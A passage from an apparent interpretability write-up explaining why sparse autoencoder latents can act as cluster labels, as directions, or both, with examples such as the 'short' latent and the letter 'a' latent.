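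### Why one latent can fit both descriptions

Latents for narrow contexts, such as the DNA latent and the latents for "the" in different subjects, act most like cluster labels, because recording only whether they fired loses little information. Position and entropy latents are much better described as directions, because they apply to nearly all text and their strength of activation carries the information. Many latents are somewhere in between, and how a latent behaves can change with the settings. The broad latent for the letter "a" did not fire with its narrower relatives at a low L0 but did at a higher one, even though its decoder vector was almost the same.

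The encoder determines which inputs a latent fires on, and that set can be as narrow as a cluster. The latent's decoder vector adds to the contributions of other active latents and can itself be a sum of simpler parts, as the meta-autoencoder results suggested for the Einstein latent.

The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues found acts like both a cluster label and a direction. The set of inputs it fires on behaves like a leaf cluster that has replaced its parent, and the network uses part of the latent's decoder vector as a direction shared with every other word that starts with S.
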